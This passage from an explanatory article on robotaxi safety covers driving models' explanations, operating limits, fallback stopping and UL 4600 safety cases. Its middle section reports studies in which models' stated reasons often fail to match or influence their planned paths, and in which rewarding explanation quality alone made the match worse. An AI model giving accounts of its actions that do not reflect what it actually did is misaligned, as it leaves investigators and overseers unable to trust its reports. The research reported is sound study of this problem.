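The teams' set-ups differ, so it is only fair to compare each team's results before and after its own changes. Jeon's team got most of its speed-up by having the model write one explanation for all six paths instead of one for each. *FlashDrive* reduced the error of a single predicted path from 1.87 to 1.66 metres, but increased the error of the best of six paths from 0.80 to 0.91 metres.

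A slow model can still advise a faster component that controls the car, as in Waymo's design. If the advice takes two seconds to arrive (an invented figure), a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 30 metres before it can respond. The advice would come in time for a burning vehicle 200 metres ahead, but too late for an officer who steps out 20 metres away.

The explanations would be valuable if they showed why a car stopped, since outsiders can rarely find out. But in Nvidia's tests, before the final stage of training, only 62 per cent of the explanations matched the car's planned path. One explanation described the car stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but in the planned path the car stopped halfway and didn't move again.

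Nvidia then used reinforcement learning to improve the explanations. When the training rewarded only their quality, their average score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share that matched the path fell to 53 per cent. Adding a reward for matching the path raised that share to 85 per cent, while close encounters rose from 5.8 to 6.2 per cent. With a third reward, for safety, close encounters fell to 3.7 per cent and 83 per cent of the explanations matched the path.

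Even an explanation that matches the path may have had no influence on it. To test this, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the text that a model had written and let it produce a new path from the same images. They might replace "stop for the pedestrian" with a statement that the way ahead was clear. Because any change of wording can shift the path slightly, they also tried a harmless paraphrase and calculated

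effect of meaning = shift after changing the meaning − shift after paraphrasing.

In all four models tested, this effect was small compared with the shift caused by blanking out the camera images. The path evidently depends much more on the images than on the stated reasons. A false explanation is therefore less likely to steer the car into danger, but investigators cannot treat the explanation as a record of why the car acted.

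*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) points out that reasoning can improve a model's driving without reflecting how the model makes its decision. With the paper's training method, explanations reflected the decision 4 per cent better than with one other method and 18 per cent better than with another, while the driving remained about as good.

### Limiting where and when the cars drive

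A company can impose an operating limit within hours, and the car needs no new skill to follow it. The Bulgarian newspaper Сега reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) that Waymo continued freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel while its commercial freeway rides were paused. These tests allow the company to collect more examples of closures with a person able to steer away from them.

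Limits on where the cars drive make the service less useful and can add risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that a trip is 10 miles by freeway or 12 by city streets, and that the cars crash once per million miles on freeways and three times per million on streets. A million trips would lead to 10 crashes by freeway and 36 by street. Avoiding freeways would reduce crashes only if closed lanes and similar dangers added more than 26 crashes per million freeway trips. This count treats all crashes alike, but hitting a road worker at freeway speed is much worse than a bump at a junction.

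A limit works only if the car or the company can tell when the car has reached it. This is easy for a closing time or a ban on all freeways, because a clock and a map are enough. A rule to avoid freeways with roadworks is harder to follow, because somebody has to know where the roadworks are. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones despite an earlier restriction and other corrective measures, according to Popa.

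Weather is a similar problem. If water covers part of the route on one trip in 1,000, and warnings keep the cars away nine times out of ten, one trip in 10,000 still meets water. In a service with 500,000 rides a week, that would be 50 rides a week. These figures are invented too, but they show why a car also needs to respond safely if it meets conditions outside its limits in the middle of a trip.

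Waymo lifts the limits in stages when it enters a new city. In August 2026 it was preparing to map the streets of a German city and then test there with specialist drivers (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). The following month it gradually opened driverless rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Waymo can also expand quickly. In October it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five markets within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Denver should be especially informative because it gets far more snow than any area covered by Waymo's published crash rates.

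Tests with a specialist aboard quickly reveal common local differences, such as an unfamiliar type of junction, but they can miss rare ones. If something happens once per million miles, the chance of missing it in 100,000 test miles is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. Specialists may also take over before it is clear what the software would have done, or take over too late, as happened in the Tempe and Dallas crashes.

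### Stopping in a better place

A car that can't continue is less dangerous on the shoulder than in a live lane. During normal driving, its planner therefore has to keep an escape route ready, for example to a shoulder, a parking bay or a quiet side street. When something fails, the car follows that route and stops at its end. It stops in its lane only if it can't go any further. Building a car that can follow an escape route costs more than building one that stops on the spot, because a car whose main computer has failed needs a second one, with its own power supply, to steer it off the road.

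How far a faulty car should drive depends on the fault. Let r₁ be the crash risk per minute of driving on and t₁ the number of minutes to a safe place. Let r₂ and t₂ be the corresponding figures for standing in the lane until help comes. The car should drive on if

r₁t₁ < r₂t₂.

As an invented example, suppose a car stopped on a freeway has a one in 1,000 chance per minute of being hit, and a crew needs 20 minutes to reach it. Waiting then carries a total risk of about 2 per cent. If the next exit is two minutes away, the car should drive there as long as the risk of doing so is below 1 per cent per minute. A car that has only lost its phone connection easily meets this condition because its sensors and brakes still work, but one that has lost its forward sensors may not. The rule fails if the car misjudges what has happened, as when Cruise's robotaxi pulled over after an impact and dragged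 the pedestrian underneath it.

If the connection fails, the car has to decide whether to keep driving using only its onboard systems. It could ignore a gap of a few seconds, as in a tunnel, and drive to a stopping place stored in its map if the gap lasts longer. But if a server failure cuts off 1,000 cars at once, they may all head for the same few parking bays. Assigning different stopping places to different cars in advance would reduce the risk that they block each other.

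A car with a working connection can still get stuck if nobody answers its request for help. In a case like the San Francisco blackout, a car that has waited a minute at a junction where the traffic lights are out could turn right and take another route instead of blocking the lane. This would shorten the queue of requests, but the car would make more decisions without a human check.

Cars can also warn each other. Suppose each car independently has a 60 per cent chance of recognising a lane closure, and the first to recognise it alerts the fleet. On average, about 0.7 cars (0.4 / 0.6) would drive into the closed lane before the warning, however many cars follow. Without sharing, four in every ten cars would drive into it. But real cars with the same software tend to miss the same closures. If none of them recognises the closure, no warning goes out until a person reports it.

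When cars share reports of road changes, false reports spread as easily as true ones. A car that mistakes a stack of stored cones for a closure could divert the whole fleet. Waiting for a second car to confirm each report prevents some of these errors but delays genuine warnings. Reports also have to expire. Each car needs its own copy of the latest reports because the event that closes a road may also bring down the phone network.

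### What a safety case must argue

A company cannot list every situation its cars will meet, so it has to argue that they will be safe enough anyway. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL 4600, a standard that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. The company chooses its own claims and evidence, and an independent assessor checks them against the standard, which sets no required number of test miles or maximum crash rate.

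For unknown situations, the argument has to address how often they are likely to occur. One way to estimate this is the Good–Turing method from statistics. If a fleet has recorded N unusual events, and N₁ kinds of event have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is roughly

N₁ / N.

In an invented example, a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events, 200 of them of a kind seen only once. About 2 per cent of its next unusual events should be of a kind it hasn't recorded before. If the cars meet one unusual event every 1,000 miles, they should meet a new kind about every 50,000 miles.

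The company must also argue that the cars will usually respond safely to something new. If they do so 99 times in 100, they respond dangerously once every 5 million miles. The 99 per cent is the hardest number to support, because engineers can't test a car on events they have not thought of. The closest substitute is to test it on real events that they held back from training. The 2 per cent estimate assumes that future streets will resemble past ones, but a new city or a first winter may bring many new kinds of event at once.

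UL 4600 therefore also requires the company to monitor the cars in use, with measures called safety performance indicators, and to correct the safety case when the evidence contradicts it. For freeway driving, one indicator could be the number of times cars enter closed lanes per million miles, with a limit set before the service starts. If the cars exceed the limit, the claim that they recognise closures is false even if nobody has crashed, and the company has to change the cars, the restrictions on their use or the argument in the safety case.
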